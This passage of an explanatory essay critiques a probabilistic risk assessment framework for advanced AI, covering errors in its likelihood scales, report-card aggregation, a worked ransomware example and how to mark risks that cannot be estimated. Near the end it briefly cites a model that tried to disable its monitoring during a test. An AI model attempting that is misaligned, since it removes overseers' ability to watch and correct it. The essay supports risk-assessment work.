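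The death thresholds rise by ever larger multiples, from about 20 to about 140, because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from AI to cascade through society. The reference examples should help assessors who have no feel for the difference between a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk. However, both scales contain mistakes:

- Seven heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 128, but it appears in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.
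- Three double sixes in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, but it appears in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.
- In the poker examples, four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) are in each other's bands.
- No level covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.
- Severity 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but severity 5 starts at only 15,000.
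- The damage threshold for severity 4 is probably ten times too low. The thresholds for levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all value a death at $10 million, which would put it at $400 billion.

The designers could easily correct these errors. Until they do, an assessor who judged a risk to be about as likely as rolling three double sixes, and chose the level on that basis, would overstate its probability more than fortyfold.

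A lookup table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A year of ransomware attacks is almost certain, and a total loss of $36 million is severity 1, so the scenario gets a risk level of 4. The filter cuts the loss to $17.4 million, but the risk level is still 4.

### The log and the report card

For every scenario, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, their possible biases and how much the result depends on each key assumption. They also record the model's version, their access to it and the period the estimate covers. A critic can then challenge one assumption instead of the whole score.

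Team members make their estimates alone, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The team keeps the highest estimate that seems well justified, to avoid understating the risk. The report card shows the highest risk level within each group of features and the highest level overall, since an average could hide a severe risk among many mild ones.

Taking the highest value biases the result upward. Suppose assessors' estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The highest of five estimates would typically be about four times too high, and the highest of ten about six times. Discussion should remove some of the more extreme estimates, but the bias would still grow with the size of the team. A longer search for scenarios also tends to raise the maximum, so a system can look more dangerous than another because its team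 searched more thoroughly. The card records who did the assessment and how deep it went, and anyone comparing two systems should check both.

Assessors also produce a matrix counting the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and an output log that records the reasoning. They always review the card alongside the matrix and the log, according to PRA for AI's project overview, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*.

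### What validation the framework has had

Specialists in risk assessment and high-consequence industries reviewed the framework as it developed. They particularly liked how it breaks down scenarios, documents uncertainty and traces pathways in both directions, and they asked for calibration exercises for assessors to do before starting. Their approval suggests that the method is sensible, but Wisakanto and colleagues report no test of whether its estimates are accurate or whether two teams would reach the same estimates, and they leave formal error bars to future research. In their own comparison of methods, they give probabilistic risk assessment the lowest of three marks for enforcing objectivity.

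The framework also lacks a full public example. In 2025, the PRA for AI website still offered the November 2024 alpha version of the workbook and listed a detailed case study of a model as an upcoming update.

A useful first test would be for two teams to assess the same system and then compare their risk levels. Raw agreement would not be enough, because some of it can arise by chance. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored 57 clinical interactions twice, and the two risk levels matched 88% of the time, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. Including both clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk scenarios would make the comparison more informative.

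### The ransomware estimate by band

A company can show its uncertainty by giving a probability for each band. Suppose that the totals for the ransomware example, $36 million before mitigation and $17.4 million after it, are medians, and that each has a 90% range extending tenfold either side. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution. The chance that the expected yearly loss exceeds x is then

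P(loss > x) = 1 − Φ((log₁₀ x − log₁₀ median) / 0.608)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The standard deviation, in powers of ten, is 1/1.645 = 0.608, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. For $100 million before mitigation, working in millions gives (2 − 1.556) / 0.608 = 0.73, and 23% of the curve lies above 0.73.

| Expected yearly loss | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
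|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 0.5% | 2% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 17.5% | 33% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 59% | 55% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 22% | 10% |
| Above $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% |

With the filter, the chance of an expected loss above $100 million falls from 23% to 11%. A card that gave only the most likely band would not show this drop, because that band is the same in both columns.

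With ranges this wide, the mean of each distribution is about 2.7 times its median. The means are $96 million before mitigation and $46 million after. An insurer setting a premium would care more about the $96 million mean than the $36 million median.

The two columns don't show how likely it is that the filter works. The chance that the true loss was lower after mitigation would be only 64% if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but above 99.9% if their correlation were 0.99. The company therefore has to report the paired change separately.

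### A reporting template

Suppose the company will release the model only if there is less than a 15% chance that the expected loss exceeds $100 million a year. The entry for ransomware might look like the one below. The figures are invented, and the evidence grades are A for real-world records, B for controlled tests and C for expert judgement alone.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminal groups use the model in ransomware attacks on small firms; total loss over one year |
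| Before mitigation | Median $36 million; 90% range $3.6 million to $360 million; mean $96 million; 23% chance of exceeding $100 million |
| After mitigation | Median $17.4 million; 90% range $1.7 million to $174 million; mean $46 million; 11% chance of exceeding $100 million |
| Paired change | 52% lower; 90% range 33% to 65% lower, if the errors have a correlation of 0.99 |
| Evidence grade | Existing crime: A. Effect of the filter: B. Effect of the model on crime: C |
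| Dissenting estimates | One of nine experts gives medians of $150 million before and $90 million after, because she expects attacks on software suppliers that many firms share |
| Assumption that would reverse the decision | The filter cuts the loss by at least 35% |
| Next review | 1 April 2027, or earlier if someone finds a reliable way around the filter |

The full card would also include the probabilities by band.

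The 35% is worked backwards from a 15% chance of exceeding $100 million. If the width of the range stays the same, the chance reaches that level when the median after mitigation is $23.4 million, which is 35% below $36 million. The range for the paired change extends just past that point, so better evidence about the filter could change the decision. The result also depends on the assumed correlation. At 0.95, the range would extend from a 77% reduction to no reduction.

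The dissenting expert's estimate matters even more. If her range is as wide as the group's, her median implies a 47% chance of exceeding $100 million after mitigation, and the company would have to hold the model back. She may be wrong, but readers should know that the decision depends on rejecting her argument.

Disagreement of this kind sometimes reflects different principles rather than noise. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three experts rating the safety of mental health AI agreed poorly, and least of all on the items with the highest stakes. It attributes their disagreement to different clinical principles, which an average would have hidden. Wisakanto and colleagues' rule of keeping the highest justified estimate gives a cautious dissenter more influence, but readers of the card can't tell whether one person holds that view or the whole team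 does.

### How a combined card goes wrong

Companies often want one grade for the whole system. If an assessor codes four levels as 1 to 4 and averages nine low risks with one critical risk, the result is 1.3, which looks low. Using the highest level avoids this but gives the same grade for one critical risk as for twelve. The number of risks matters because if each of twelve independent scenarios has a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 72%. A better card omits the overall grade, names the worst scenario and shows how many scenarios fall at each level. Someone has to remove duplicates before counting, because the framework deliberately lets its categories overlap. For example, the same ransomware pathway could appear under software knowledge, tool access and economic harm.

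Bands give assessors a reason to lower estimates that fall just above an edge, since trimming a median from $10.1 million to $9.9 million moves the risk down a level. With the tenfold range used above, the same change lowers the chance of exceeding $10 million only from 50.3% to 49.7%, so assessors have much less to gain from it if the card shows this chance. A release rule based on probability also has an edge, and an assessor could still be tempted to turn 15.1% into 14.9%. The company should therefore collect the estimates before telling assessors where the limit is, and publish any later changes with the reasons for them.

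Someone summarizing a wide range may also replace it with its midpoint. The midpoint of $3.6 million to $360 million is about $182 million, five times the median and nearly twice the mean. Giving only the median is little better, because it leaves out how wide the range is. If the range before mitigation were $12 million to $108 million, the median would still be $36 million, but the chance of exceeding $100 million would be 6% instead of 23%. A summary with room for only two figures should give the median and the chance of exceeding the company's limit.

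The workbook assigns risk levels only to fully assessed scenarios, so a scenario without a likelihood estimate would be missing from the report card. This is the most serious omission, and a reader may take it to mean that the risk is small. Entering a zero would be worse, because the framework's lowest likelihood level includes provably impossible events.

The card should mark a risk "not estimable" if assessors have examined it but can't place it in a range narrow enough to guide a decision. A risk that nobody has examined should be marked "not assessed" instead. Each "not estimable" entry should explain why the risk can't be estimated, what evidence exists and what would make an estimate possible. For the earlier example of the model that tried to disable its monitoring, the entry might give the test result and add that nobody knows how often such an attempt would succeed outside a test.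 If the card includes a total, it should list the risks that the total excludes.

Wisakanto and colleagues would probably use this mark sparingly. They argue that a reasoned estimate within an order of magnitude is more useful than calling a catastrophe "plausible", and that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. Their argument is strongest when every value in the range leads to the same decision. If a yearly probability could be anywhere from one in a billion to 5%, choosing a middle band would only hide the uncertainty. The company could instead base the decision on a scenario or a capability, as the Oxford memo recommends when error bars are too wide.

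A company could misuse the "not estimable" mark to avoid publishing an alarming number. To prevent this, the mark should trigger the same precautions as the highest level that the evidence can't rule out. The company would then have a reason to look for better evidence, because it could relax those precautions only with a defensible estimate.
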